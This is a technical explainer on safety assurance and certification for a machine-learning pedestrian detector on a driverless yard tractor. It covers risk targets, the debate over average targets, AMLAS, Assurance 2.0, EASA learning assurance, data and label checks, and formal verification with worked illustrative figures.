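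The analysis has to cover the safe responses too. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Such interference often happens because a vehicle stops when it cannot handle a situation. The tractor should not stop across the yard's fire lane. If snow starts during a trip, the tractor also has to recognise that it has left its ODD and reach a safe place without relying on the performance that the certifier approved.

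### Allocating the target to the network

The applicant now has a target of one serious collision per million hours. To keep the arithmetic simple, this target covers only collisions with people in the tractor's path whom it fails to detect. Brake failures, swinging trailers and cyberattacks need their own allowances, and a notified body should check that the total risk is still acceptable. It should also ask about the size of the fleet. As an illustration, twenty tractors that each run 5,000 hours a year would have about one serious collision every ten years at this rate.

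Suppose a person is in the tractor's path once every ten hours, and that a collision follows if neither the network nor the scanner responds. This is pessimistic, since some people would jump aside. If the network misses one person in 1,000 and the scanner independently fails one time in 100 (all illustrative), the rate of collisions is:

0.1 per hour × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per hour

The scanner alone would leave one collision per 1,000 hours, so the network has to reduce the risk by a further factor of 1,000 to reach one collision per million hours. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the scanner is no more likely to fail when the network has missed someone than at other times, which the applicant will have to check in service.

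The scanner also has to be able to stop the tractor in time. Ordinary braking from 15 km/h takes 5.6 metres, which is longer than the scanner's 3-metre zone, so the scanner would deserve no credit at that speed. The applicant therefore adds an emergency brake, triggered by the scanner, that slows the tractor at 5 m/s² (illustrative):

4.17 × 0.3 + 4.17² / (2 × 5) ≈ 3.0 m

This only just fits, so a cautious certifier would ask for some margin. Such hard braking could shift the load on a trailer, so the network still has to act first in normal use. The scanner's failure rate of one in 100 includes cases where someone steps in from the side when the tractor is already too close.

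Other allocations would give the same total. A network that missed one person in 100 would be enough if the scanner failed only one time in 1,000. An applicant would usually prefer this allocation because a conventional scanner is easier to certify, but here the scanner's short range limits how much it can reduce the risk. The frequency of encounters matters as much as either device. If the yard's owner opened a new footpath and someone was in the tractor's path every hour, the risk would be ten times the target, even though the tractor had not changed.

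### The dispute over average targets

One miss in 1,000 is an average over everyone the tractor meets. Suppose 5% of encounters involve mechanics crouching beside trailers, and the network misses one in 100 of them. It still meets the target if it misses about one in 1,900 of everyone else (all illustrative):

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.00053 ≈ 0.001

A mechanic in the tractor's path is then 19 times as likely to be hit as another worker, but the hourly figure does not show this difference.

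Koopman has objected to average targets for years, often with Widen, a law professor. They imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would reject that outcome because the benefits and harms fall on different people. A 2020 expert report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

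Their other main objection concerns reckless behaviour. The law judges a driver by what happened in the particular case, so 40 years without an accident do not excuse someone who drives drunk through a red light and causes a crash. Koopman and Widen argue that a computer driver should be treated the same way. Regulators have acted on a similar view, and Tesla had to recall cars that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. If the tractor's designers let it ignore a stop line whenever the yard looked empty, its good average safety record would be a poor excuse if it hit someone there.

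An average can also hide which part of a system is reducing the risk. Koopman and Widen use the term *risk subsidy* for cases where a vehicle's automatic emergency brake prevents so many crashes that it masks a computer driver that is worse than a human one. The yard tractor could benefit in the same way if the applicant compared it with old tractors that had no scanner. A fairer comparison would be with a human driver in a tractor that has the same scanner and emergency brake.

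Koopman now proposes a list of constraints, each with its own threshold. They include a positive risk balance, no substantially higher risk for any identifiable group, and obeying the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to. The vehicle has to meet every constraint, so a very good result on one cannot make up for failure on another.

Defenders of a positive risk balance have a serious moral argument. If automated cars would save 1,000 occupants and kill 100 more pedestrians, a regulator who refuses them lets 900 more people die. Those 900 people are as real as the pedestrians, even though nobody can name them in advance. Koopman and Widen cite a report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the case for deploying the technology once it is 10% better than human drivers, because waiting until it is nearly perfect would lead to more deaths.

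Favarò and colleagues at Waymo argue that a developer can and should assess both average outcomes and whether the system behaves well in single events. They call choosing between the two a "false choice". They describe twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. One compares predicted collision rates with a human benchmark at each level of severity, another covers traffic rules, and a third covers pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

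This brings the two sides closer than their rhetoric suggests, but they still disagree about how to weigh the criteria. Favarò and colleagues assess them together, because they think nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into a single number. Koopman would treat a failure on any one constraint as decisive. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell how much additional risk to pedestrians would stop a release, and Waymo has an obvious interest in keeping that threshold flexible.

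Koopman's approach gives a certifier a firmer requirement to enforce, but someone has to choose the groups, and each one needs its own evidence. If mechanics account for 5% of encounters, the applicant needs about 20 times as much ordinary operation to observe a given number of encounters with mechanics as to observe the same number of encounters overall. The list of groups could grow without end on public roads, but it is short in a fenced yard. The notified body could therefore reasonably require that the network in the yard miss no more than one in 1,000 overall and no more than one in 500 (an illustrative figure) of any listed group. The network in the example would fail this requirement because it misses too many mechanics.

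### From an hourly rate to a perception requirement

A developer still cannot train or test the network directly against a limit on missed encounters, because the network processes one picture at a time. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and a person comes into view 20 metres ahead. The tractor needs 5.6 metres to stop, so it must detect the person within the first 14.4 metres. It covers that distance in about 3.5 seconds, during which the camera takes 34 pictures.

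Now suppose the network misses the person in 10% of pictures (all figures are illustrative). If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the person in all 34 pictures would be 0.1³⁴, which is effectively zero. But if the network missed every crouching person and no one else, and one person in ten was crouching, it would miss one encounter in ten, which is 100 times the allowance. The error rate per picture is the same in both cases, so the certifier cannot tell from it whether the tractor meets its target.

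Errors also differ in their consequences. The network may detect a person but place them a metre to the left, outside the tractor's path, or detect them half a second too late. Missing someone behind the fence does no harm. Making the network more sensitive would reduce missed detections but make the tractor stop more often for shadows and pallets.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too superficial. Engineers have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the network must still detect one, and how many misclassifications in a row the system can tolerate. Burton writes the result as a contract. Whenever an input satisfies the assumptions A about the surroundings, the output must satisfy the guarantees G. Since nobody can prove this for every input,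 the practical condition is a probability:

P(G | A) ≥ AC

The acceptance criterion, AC, is 0.999 for the tractor if each input is a complete encounter. The probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in the operational design domain (ODD), and Burton notes that nobody can know this distribution perfectly for a complex system. A simple count of failures in a test set weights every sample equally, so a set with few crouching mechanics would overstate the network's performance.

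For the tractor, the contract might cover encounters in which a person is in the path and at least half visible. In 999 of 1,000 such encounters, the network must place the person within half a metre of their true position in three successive pictures before the tractor comes within 6 metres. An experienced engineer could defend each of these illustrative numbers, but there is no accepted method for deriving them from the hourly target or for showing that a network that meets them will meet the target. Developing one is an unsolved research problem and would require a model of how errors persist from one picture to the next and which patterns of error lead to a collision.

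In the meantime, the applicant can replay recordings of whole approaches through the network and the braking program, and count missed encounters instead of missed pictures. The count is valid only for that combination of network, program and speed. If the applicant later changed the braking program to wait for four detections instead of three, the error allowance for the same network would change.

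## Building the assurance case

The applicant now has to convince the notified body that the network misses no more than one encounter in 1,000. Test results alone are not enough. Suppose the network missed two people in 5,000 recorded approaches. The notified body would still need to know whether the recordings resemble the yard, whether someone marked every person in them correctly, and whether the tested network is the one on the tractor. In the assurance case, the applicant has to answer these questions and explain how the test results show that the network meets the target.

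*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers are supposed to start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they decommission the system.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the tractor stops within 5.6 metres". *Evidence* is a record that establishes a fact, such as a report of brake tests. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to accept the claim. *Context* specifies what the terms in the case refer to, such as the software version and the limits of the ODD. An *assumption* is something the case relies on without proof, for example that the yard's mechanics replace worn brake pads.

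According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), engineers usually draw the case as a tree, in one of two notations that emerged in the 1990s. Either notation can express the same case. In *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), a claim is a "goal", the way of breaking it down is a "strategy", and a piece of evidence is a "solution". Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols at the side. *Claims, Arguments, Evidence* (CAE) has fewer symbols. An argument box joins each claim to its support, and an assumption can appear as a *side claim*, which needs support like any other claim.

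Neither notation guarantees sound reasoning. An author can draw a box of test results under a safety claim without explaining why the results are enough. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) warns that a conclusion's validity is undefined unless the author states a justification. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), UL 4600 counts an argument as valid if evidence supports every claim and itself rests on objective data. The applicant and the certifier still have to decide how strong that support must be.

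### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York wrote the best-known method for learned components, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). They published it as guidance in 2021 and in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. It divides the work into six stages and gives a GSN pattern for each, which is a ready-made argument with blanks for the details of the system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out what each stage requires:

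| Stage | What the applicant must produce | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role; the safety requirements on the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements on the model's performance and robustness; a check that they are the right ones | The model's requirements capture what the component's requirements intend |
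| 3. Data | Requirements on the data; separate sets for development, internal tests and verification; a log and validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The development of the model was sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests and, where possible, mathematical proofs | The model meets its safety requirements on inputs it did not meet in development |
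| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about the final hardware and surroundings; integration tests | The component still meets its requirements once installed |

The AMLAS pattern assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole system have given the component the right requirements, which must be shown in the wider safety case. If the tractor's applicant had miscalculated the allowance of one miss in 1,000, the tractor could still be dangerous even if the case for the network had no flaws.

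The next stage turns a requirement about the world into one about a model. In the original guidance, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) start with a rule that the car must identify pedestrians in their correct position from 50 metres. For the model, this means the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them.

Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a stop-sign detector, which must find a sign in 95% of the pictures taken within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. They convert these requirements and a limit on false detections into a single standard score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The 95% rule has the same weakness as the tractor's error rate per picture, since a detector could satisfy it and still miss one sign in 20 completely. Paterson and colleagues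 require a justification for the chosen score, and they list precise safety metrics among the open questions. AMLAS therefore shows the applicant where in the argument to link pictures to collisions, but does not supply the link.

The applicant must argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The stop-sign developers have photographs from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so they must remove signs that British roads do not have. They also have too few pictures of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. In the learning stage, they record why they chose that type of network and how they selected one model from the many they trained.

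Developers must not have access to the verification data. To expose weaknesses, the data should contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than normal operation does, such as a half-hidden sign in fog. Because the miss rate on such a set does not estimate the rate in service, the tractor's applicant also needs recordings of ordinary operation. The deployed stop-sign detector has to run on a small computer that stores the weights with less precision, so the developers repeat the tests on that computer.

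### What happened when engineers used AMLAS

A Swedish group from research institutes and industry ran what it believes was the first comprehensive trial independent of the York team. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's system, SMIRK, which brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Radar finds an object ahead, and a neural network decides whether it is a pedestrian. A run-time monitor then rejects detections that look unlike the training images, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The group chose a minimal ODD and still needed 34 pieces of evidence and a large safety case.

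On the independent verification pictures, the network alone missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, far below the limit of 7%. However, it made false detections in 0.21% of pictures, above the limit of 0.1%. Adding the monitor reduced false detections to 0.015% of pictures but raised the share of pedestrians missed to 3.2%. This increase was much larger than on the developers' own test data, where the monitor had raised misses only from 0.28% to 0.31%.

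The detailed results also show the problem with averages. Across all distances, the monitor added 2,762 misses, 2,546 of which involved men. The miss rate for men rose from under 0.1% to nearly 4%, while the rate for women stayed at about 0.1%. SMIRK passed because both rates were within the limit.

Borg and colleagues also required that no more than 3% of five-picture sequences contain two or more misses. With the monitor, 2.3% did. The tractor needs a requirement on persistent errors, and a rule like this partly provides it.

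In 25 simulated encounters, SMIRK detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit two pedestrians because they started only 15 or 20 metres away and it was moving fast. The assurance case for the network was sound in both collisions, and only an assurance case for the whole vehicle could have addressed them.

Most applicants would recognise the group's practical difficulties. Nothing appears in a simulator unless someone programs it, so the network saw very few objects that were not people. The team took a long time to agree on how to count errors, because a pedestrian the network has detected counts as a false detection if the box around them fits badly. Industrial partners did not want their names associated with a safety case because they feared liability.

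Paterson and colleagues report uses in other fields. Scoping and requirements were the hardest stages for a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. Deployment of a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed that it could detect cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original analysis had not included this hazard, so the team had to return to the first stage.

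These trials show that engineers can carry out the method and that doing so makes them notice things. It is still unclear whether an AMLAS case helps a certifier tell a safe component from an unsafe one, and the York team is continuing its evaluation. The method concentrates on supervised learning before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, but demonstrates it only on a worked example of a delivery vehicle. Later work is planned on a physical robot.

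### Assurance 2.0: making each step hold

AMLAS sets out which claims an applicant should make. Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is a method for checking that each claim follows from the ones beneath it. They observe that steps in current cases are often *inductive*, meaning the lower claims make the upper one likely. They want steps to be *deductive* wherever possible, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are.

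Suppose the tractor's applicant writes that the network detects people who are standing, walking or cycling, and concludes that it detects people in the yard. This step is inductive. To make it deductive, the applicant has to add a side claim that everyone in the yard is standing, walking or cycling. That claim is false, because mechanics sometimes crouch beside trailers. The original argument had the same gap, but the side claim makes it explicit, so a reader can challenge it. If the applicant cannot yet fill such a gap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim that reads "something missing here", with no evidence under it, as a reminder.

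They limit each step to one of five building blocks. An author can split a claim into parts, replace it with an equivalent one, make a vague claim precise, calculate a value, or connect a claim to evidence.

While writing, the author also searches for *defeaters*, specific reasons the case might be wrong. A *rebutting* defeater suggests that the claim is false, such as a video of the network missing a worker. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the support for the claim without suggesting that it is false, for example if the test recordings came from a different yard. Bloomfield and Rushby demonstrate the search on a report that a system "passed N tests". An unreliable system would also pass N tests eventually if nobody counted the failures in between, so they change the claim to N successive successes and no other failures. They then ask how anyone knows that the tests judged each outcome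 correctly, which adds another branch to the case.

Evidence also has to discriminate between the claim and its opposite. For evidence *e* and claim *c*, one measure of this is:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the network detects everyone in 100 recorded approaches. A network that misses one person in 1,000 would do this with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, and one that misses one in 500, twice the allowance, would do it with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. The measure is about 0.05, close to zero, so the perfect score is very weak evidence that the network meets the target. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating such numbers, but they think asking the question informally improves a case.

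The case is ready when the team has dealt with every known defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI, requires the team to refute each one or accept it openly as a residual doubt. This relies on the team looking hard for faults in its own work, which is one reason certifiers review the case independently.

### Burton's four kinds of evidence

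Burton starts from the causes of failure. A gap in the training data leaves the model with a weakness, which Burton calls an *insufficiency*. When a triggering condition exposes the weakness, the model makes an error. The error becomes a failure if nothing afterwards compensates for it. In the yard, for example, the training pictures might include few people in dark raincoats. A failure would occur if a worker in a dark raincoat crossed between two floodlights, the network classified the path as empty, and no later check caught the error.

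Burton matches this chain with four kinds of evidence:

- **The measured failure rate** of the complete function, including any checks on the network's output.
- **Tests for particular weaknesses** in the model, such as errors that cluster in successive pictures.
- **Measures during operation**, with the proportion of remaining errors that they catch.
- **Measures during design**, such as more balanced training data or a narrower ODD.

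The measured rate can be compared directly with the target, but it covers only the inputs in the test. The other evidence has to show why the result should hold for other inputs. Suppose the network alone would miss four people in 1,000, and a program that follows each person from picture to picture recovers three-quarters of them, leaving one miss in 1,000. The program can bridge a brief gap in detection, but it cannot recover a mechanic whom the network never detected. Burton therefore wants the proportion recovered to be given separately for each class of error.

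An applicant could complete all six AMLAS stages without showing that the weaknesses it tested are the ones that lead to collisions. Burton's chain makes that connection but takes the requirements as given, whereas AMLAS requires the applicant to justify them. Burton also admits that a "leap of faith" remains between the collected evidence and the real failure rate. Under Assurance 2.0, the applicant would have to state that leap explicitly as a side claim.

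### A fragment of the tractor's case

The top claim of the fragment is that, within the ODD, the network misses at most one person in 1,000 who are in the tractor's path. Its context is the written definition of that ODD and one frozen version of the network. A detection counts only if it meets the earlier rule of three successive pictures, accurate to half a metre, before the tractor comes within 6 metres. The applicant splits the claim into five:

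| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Detection under this rule leaves the tractor enough room to stop | Brake tests with loaded trailers; recorded approaches replayed through the braking program |
| The recordings match the people, postures, light and weather in the yard | A survey of who crosses the yard and when, compared with the recordings |
| The labels in the recordings are correct | A second team's labels for a random sample |
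| The network missed few enough people in recordings that its developers never saw | An independent test report and a calculation of the miss rate it supports |
| The installed network behaves like the tested one | The same recordings run on the tractor's own computer |

A side claim is that these five together are enough for the top claim. The applicant needs a similar argument for each group of people with its own limit, such as the mechanics.

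The recordings can match the yard only as it was when the applicant made them, so the fragment also assumes that the mix of people will stay the same. If the yard's owner opened a repair bay and the mechanics' share of encounters doubled from 5% to 10%, the miss rates from the earlier example would give an overall rate of:

0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.00053 ≈ 0.0015

The network would then miss three people in 2,000 instead of two (all figures are illustrative). The top claim would be false, even though every test report in the case would still be accurate.

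### Argument or checklist?

A regulator could avoid much of this work by prescribing a checklist, such as a minimum number of images and a fixed list of tests. Every applicant would then know the cost in advance, and a certifier could compare two tractors item by item.

A goal-based argument lets the applicant choose evidence that suits an unusual machine and use new test methods without waiting for a committee. But building the argument takes effort, and the results can be inconsistent. SMIRK's case was large even for a toy system. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that nervous authors pad cases with evidence "just in case". Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that organisations use the same terms differently, so one team's "robustness claim" may not be comparable with another's.

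Lee and colleagues propose a shared vocabulary that sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven families. They add templates for whole cases and smaller patterns for recurring problems. In one pattern, developers argue by comparison with an existing system when nobody knows the right answers. Another is for models that change after approval. The scheme is mainly for generative AI, whose abilities developers discover after training and whose supplier may update it without notice. The tractor's frozen detector has neither problem, but its applicant could still use the vocabulary. The vocabulary will not make cases fully comparable, because its categories overlap by design, so two teams could label the same claim differently.

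Reusable patterns are a compromise between the two approaches. Most research on them aims to improve quality and save effort, according to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026). Paterson and colleagues caution that reusing an argument where it does not apply can be dangerous, and a hurried team may fill in a pattern without checking whether it fits.

For learned components, a pure checklist would be premature. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) found no industry consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a safety-critical model, and the standards published since then still leave that judgement to assessors. A fixed list of tests would make cases easy to compare but would not show that any case was good enough. Notified bodies could, however, prescribe the main claims and let applicants choose the evidence. If everyone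 seeking certification for a driverless tractor had to address the five sub-claims above, a certifier could compare their responses and quickly notice a missing one.

### Is anything missing?

The side claim in the tractor's fragment, that the five sub-claims are enough, is the hardest part to support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists incompleteness, such as an untreated hazard, as a defeater in its own right. For a conventional valve, engineers can work through the drawing part by part and argue that they have covered everything, but they have no equivalent of that drawing for all the ways a person can appear in a camera image.

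*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* traces the difficulty to a gap between what people mean by a word such as "pedestrian" and what any specification of it contains. Engineers can describe the possible inputs only in qualitative terms, so they may miss a feature that matters. More testing measures the failure rate more precisely but does not show that the tests covered the right things. The paper cites one learned function for which engineers did build a convincing and comprehensive case. The task and the model were both simple enough for them to determine the relevant properties with high certainty.

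For harder tasks, the paper recommends simplifying the problem. A designer could restrict the surroundings, or require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. The tractor's scanner already detects every obstacle, which is why its range has to be short. Completeness therefore makes the system less useful, a loss the applicant hoped to avoid by adding the network.

Researchers don't yet know how to show that an argument about a learned component is complete. A solution would have to put an upper limit on the risk from undiscovered defeaters, perhaps by using the rate at which engineers are still finding new ones. For now, the applicant can record who searched for defeaters, how, and what they found, and the certifier has to judge whether the search was good enough.

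## Checking the data, the training and the trained network

The applicant now has to produce evidence for three claims in the tractor's assurance case: the recordings match the yard, their labels are correct, and the installed network behaves like the tested one. EASA explains how to do this in Issue 2 of its concept paper, under the heading of *learning assurance*, the planned activities that give confidence in the data, the training and the resulting model. EASA wrote the paper for aviation, but little of this part depends on flying, so the tractor's applicant can use it too.

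### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the requirements on the whole system to the code, then up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole. In a project that ended in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software, turned the V into a W. It has two low points because engineers produce the network twice, first by training it and then by converting it to run on the machine's own computer. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps, which for the tractor would look like this:

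1. **Requirements.** Engineers pass the system's requirements down to the network, such as at most one missed encounter in 1,000, and define what the data must contain.
2. **Data management.** They collect, label and clean the recordings and divide them into three sets. Developers train on the *training set* and compare candidate networks on the *validation set*, but leave the *test set* alone until they have chosen one.
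3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they choose the types of network to try, the error that training will minimise, and the results they will accept.
4. **Training.** They train, check, adjust and repeat until one network does well enough on the validation set.
5. **Learning process verification.** Testers run that network on the test set, study its failures, and try it on noisy or foggy pictures. Safety engineers use the results in the hazard assessment.
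6. **Implementation.** Programmers convert the network for the tractor's computer.
7. **Inference model verification.** Testers repeat the checks on the converted network. (*Inference* means running a trained network on new inputs.)
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** Reviewers go back over the data and the training records to confirm that the ODD was right, that the data covered it, and that nobody skipped a step.
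9. **Requirements verification.** Testers check the complete tractor in the ordinary way.

The work overlaps with the six stages of AMLAS. The W differs mainly in having separate requirements and tests for the conversion, and in ending with a second check of the data.

### Testing the data against the ODD

In EASA's usage, the learned component has its own ODD, which is more detailed than the description of where the whole system may operate. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the car industry uses the same term for the whole system, so applicants who work with both sets of documents have to say which meaning they intend. For the tractor's camera, the component's ODD would add ranges for brightness, contrast and blur from vibration to the yard's weather and speed limits. A run-time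 monitor can later use the same ranges to recognise unfamiliar pictures.

A data set is *complete* if it contains every kind of situation in the ODD, and *representative* if they occur in the right proportions. One way to test completeness is to divide the range of each parameter into steps and count the recordings in each combination. For illustration, suppose the applicant has 5,000 recorded approaches and distinguishes five light levels, four kinds of weather, six postures, five distances and four degrees of concealment. That makes 2,400 combinations with about two recordings each on average, and many would have none. EASA asks for performance tests that cover all pairs of parameters, which here means only 229 pairs of values. The tests would have to include a crouching person under floodlights, for example, but not necessarily one who is also in the rain and half hidden by a trailer.

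The grid also contains only the parameters that somebody thought of. If clothing is not one of them, the worker in the hooded raincoat belongs in the same box as everyone else, and that box can look full even when the data contain no hooded raincoats.

For representativeness, standard statistical tests can compare the recordings with a survey of the yard. If mechanics account for 5% of encounters, 5,000 recordings should include about 250 of them. Suppose there are only 180 (illustrative). A chi-square test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

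(180 − 250)² / 250 + (4,820 − 4,750)² / 4,750 ≈ 20.6

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 only one time in 20, so the recordings contain too few mechanics. EASA considers such tests suitable for simple quantities like the time of day, but possibly too shallow for images, because nobody can list all the backgrounds a picture might have. Engineers can instead compress each picture to two or three numbers, plot the results and look for empty regions. They can also build a function that estimates whether a data set comes from the ODD, and check that the function accepts suitable data and rejects the rest. EASA wants the applicant to set requirements for the method before choosing it, since it is otherwise easy to find a method that makes the data look good.

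### What MLEAP tried

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out which methods work in practice. *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, 2024) reports trials on three tasks. One system transcribed air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong. Another looked for damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third advised drones on how to avoid collisions.

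The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. They tried methods first on small practice data, then on larger data sets they knew well, and finally on the aviation tasks. They dismissed few of the methods, but none could isolate even some of the factors, largely because most were designed for other purposes. The methods gave no helpful results for speech. Belkacem and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough and that experts have to interpret every result. A certifier therefore has to ask which parameters the experts considered and why they thought the list was long enough, rather than compare a completeness score with a threshold.

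The project also examined *generalisation*, which is how well a network performs on inputs it did not see in training. EASA asks applicants for a limit on the gap G between the error rate in development and the error rate in operation. A classical result gives one:

G < √( [d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N )

N is the number of training examples, d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the family of models is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. In an illustrative case with 100,000 pictures, δ = 0.05 and d = 10,000 (low for a neural network), the limit is 0.55. The error rate in the yard could be 55 percentage points higher than in training, so the limit is useless for a network that is allowed to miss only one encounter in 1,000. Reducing the limit to 0.001 would take about 170 billion pictures. Researchers have since derived tighter limits, and MLEAP obtained precise ones for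 moderately sized networks, but its results for deep networks were inconclusive. Even a tight limit depends on the training data coming from the same distribution as the inputs in service, so it cannot make up for a poor survey of the yard.

The alternative is to measure the error rate on a large separate test set, so the quality of that set is critical. Belkacem and colleagues add that an accuracy of 95% means little until someone has examined how the errors in the other 5% are distributed. The example of the tractor and the crouching mechanics illustrates this.

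### Label errors and leakage

Testers judge the network against the labels, and EASA asks for special attention to them when people label the pictures by hand. Random labelling mistakes do limited damage, but mistakes that match the network's own are much worse, because testers then count a miss as a correct answer.

As an illustration, suppose the labellers overlook ten people in 5,000 recorded approaches, mostly dark figures between floodlights. The network misses five of those ten and two people whom the labellers did mark. The test report shows only two misses, or 0.4 per 1,000 approaches, but the network actually missed seven, or 1.4 per 1,000. If the permitted rate lies between these two figures, the network passes when it should fail.

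The tractor's case relies on a second team labelling a random sample. A sample of 500 approaches would include about one of the ten overlooked people, and the second team may overlook the same dark figure. A better check would use a source that does not depend on visible light, such as a thermal camera running during the recordings. It would also help to examine every case where the network detects someone the labellers did not mark, although this cannot reveal people both missed.

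Test results can also look too good if information from the test set influences development, which is called *leakage*. For safety-related uses, EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the other sets. Video data can meet this rule and still leak, because successive pictures are nearly identical. The tractor's camera takes ten pictures a second. If the applicant picked 20% of them at random for testing and trained on the rest, about 96% of the test pictures would have an immediate neighbour in the training set (illustrative). The network could then do well by memorising how a particular worker looked on one morning. The applicant should therefore keep all recordings from the same day in one set, and preferably all recordings of the same worker too.

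Repeated use of a test set causes a slower kind of leakage. In an illustrative case, a network misses one person in 500, twice the allowed rate. It would miss about ten people in 5,000 approaches, but there is a 7% chance that it would miss five or fewer and appear to meet the target. If the applicant tested ten such networks and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one appeared to pass would be about 50%. EASA warns that going back to the data or the training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set, so the applicant may need to record a new one. A certifier can ask for a log of every time anyone ran a network on the test data, which takes little effort to keep but is hard to reconstruct later.

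### From the trained network to the installed one

To fit the network on the tractor's small computer, programmers remove the parts used only in training, convert the rest to another file format, and often store the weights with fewer digits. The processor may also add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after these changes.

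If a change alters the network's behaviour, as cutting out weak connections can, EASA requires engineers to assess it as part of training and repeat the verification. If they expect no effect beyond rounding, they have to set a tolerance in advance and show that the versions before and after the change agree within it. Testers then run the same test set on the installed version and explain any difference in the results.

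Small differences in the network's scores can affect when the tractor brakes. Suppose the network reports a person when its score exceeds 0.5, and rounding lowers one score from 0.503 to 0.498. The braking program waits for three successive detections, so missing one can restart the count. The tractor travels 1.25 metres while the camera takes three more pictures (all figures are illustrative). The average error rate might hardly change, because rounding lowers some scores and raises others, so the applicant should compare the two versions separately for each approach the tractor makes.

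EASA considers its existing guidance adequate for many kinds of chip, but says that graphics processors, on which most networks run, will need their own. Tasks inside these chips can interfere with each other in complex ways, and their timing can vary from run to run. The camera used to make the training recordings may also be better than the one on the tractor, and tests that feed recorded files into the computer will not reveal the difference. EASA therefore wants the network tested on its final computer, and then tested further with the real sensors connected.

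### Proving a property for every input

All these tests examine one input at a time. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to establish a property for a whole set of inputs at once. If f is the network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs, the property is:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove such a property or to find a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Most verifiers start by calculating limits on the output. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b:

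y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If a and b each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 0.2. The same is true of ReLU(b − a), so the sum of the two, y, is at most 0.4.

This *interval bound* is correct but too loose. The network calculates the distance between a and b, which is at most 0.2. The method overestimates this maximum because it treats the two ReLU terms as unrelated, although they cannot both be positive. If the requirement were y ≤ 0.3, the verifier could not yet prove it, even though it is true.

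Splitting the input ranges gives a tighter limit on y. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.5, then a − b is at most 0.1 and b − a is at most 0.2, so y ≤ 0.3. The other half of a's range gives the same limit, and this is enough to prove the requirement. If the verifier also halves b's range, each of the four resulting boxes gives y ≤ 0.2, the true maximum.

A cleverer bound gets there without splitting. For any z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. Substituting a − b and b − a gives:

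y ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 0.1 + 0.5(b − a) + 0.1 = 0.2

The terms in a and b cancel because the lines preserve the connection that intervals discard. Modern verifiers combine such lines with splitting and use graphics processors to handle many pieces at once.

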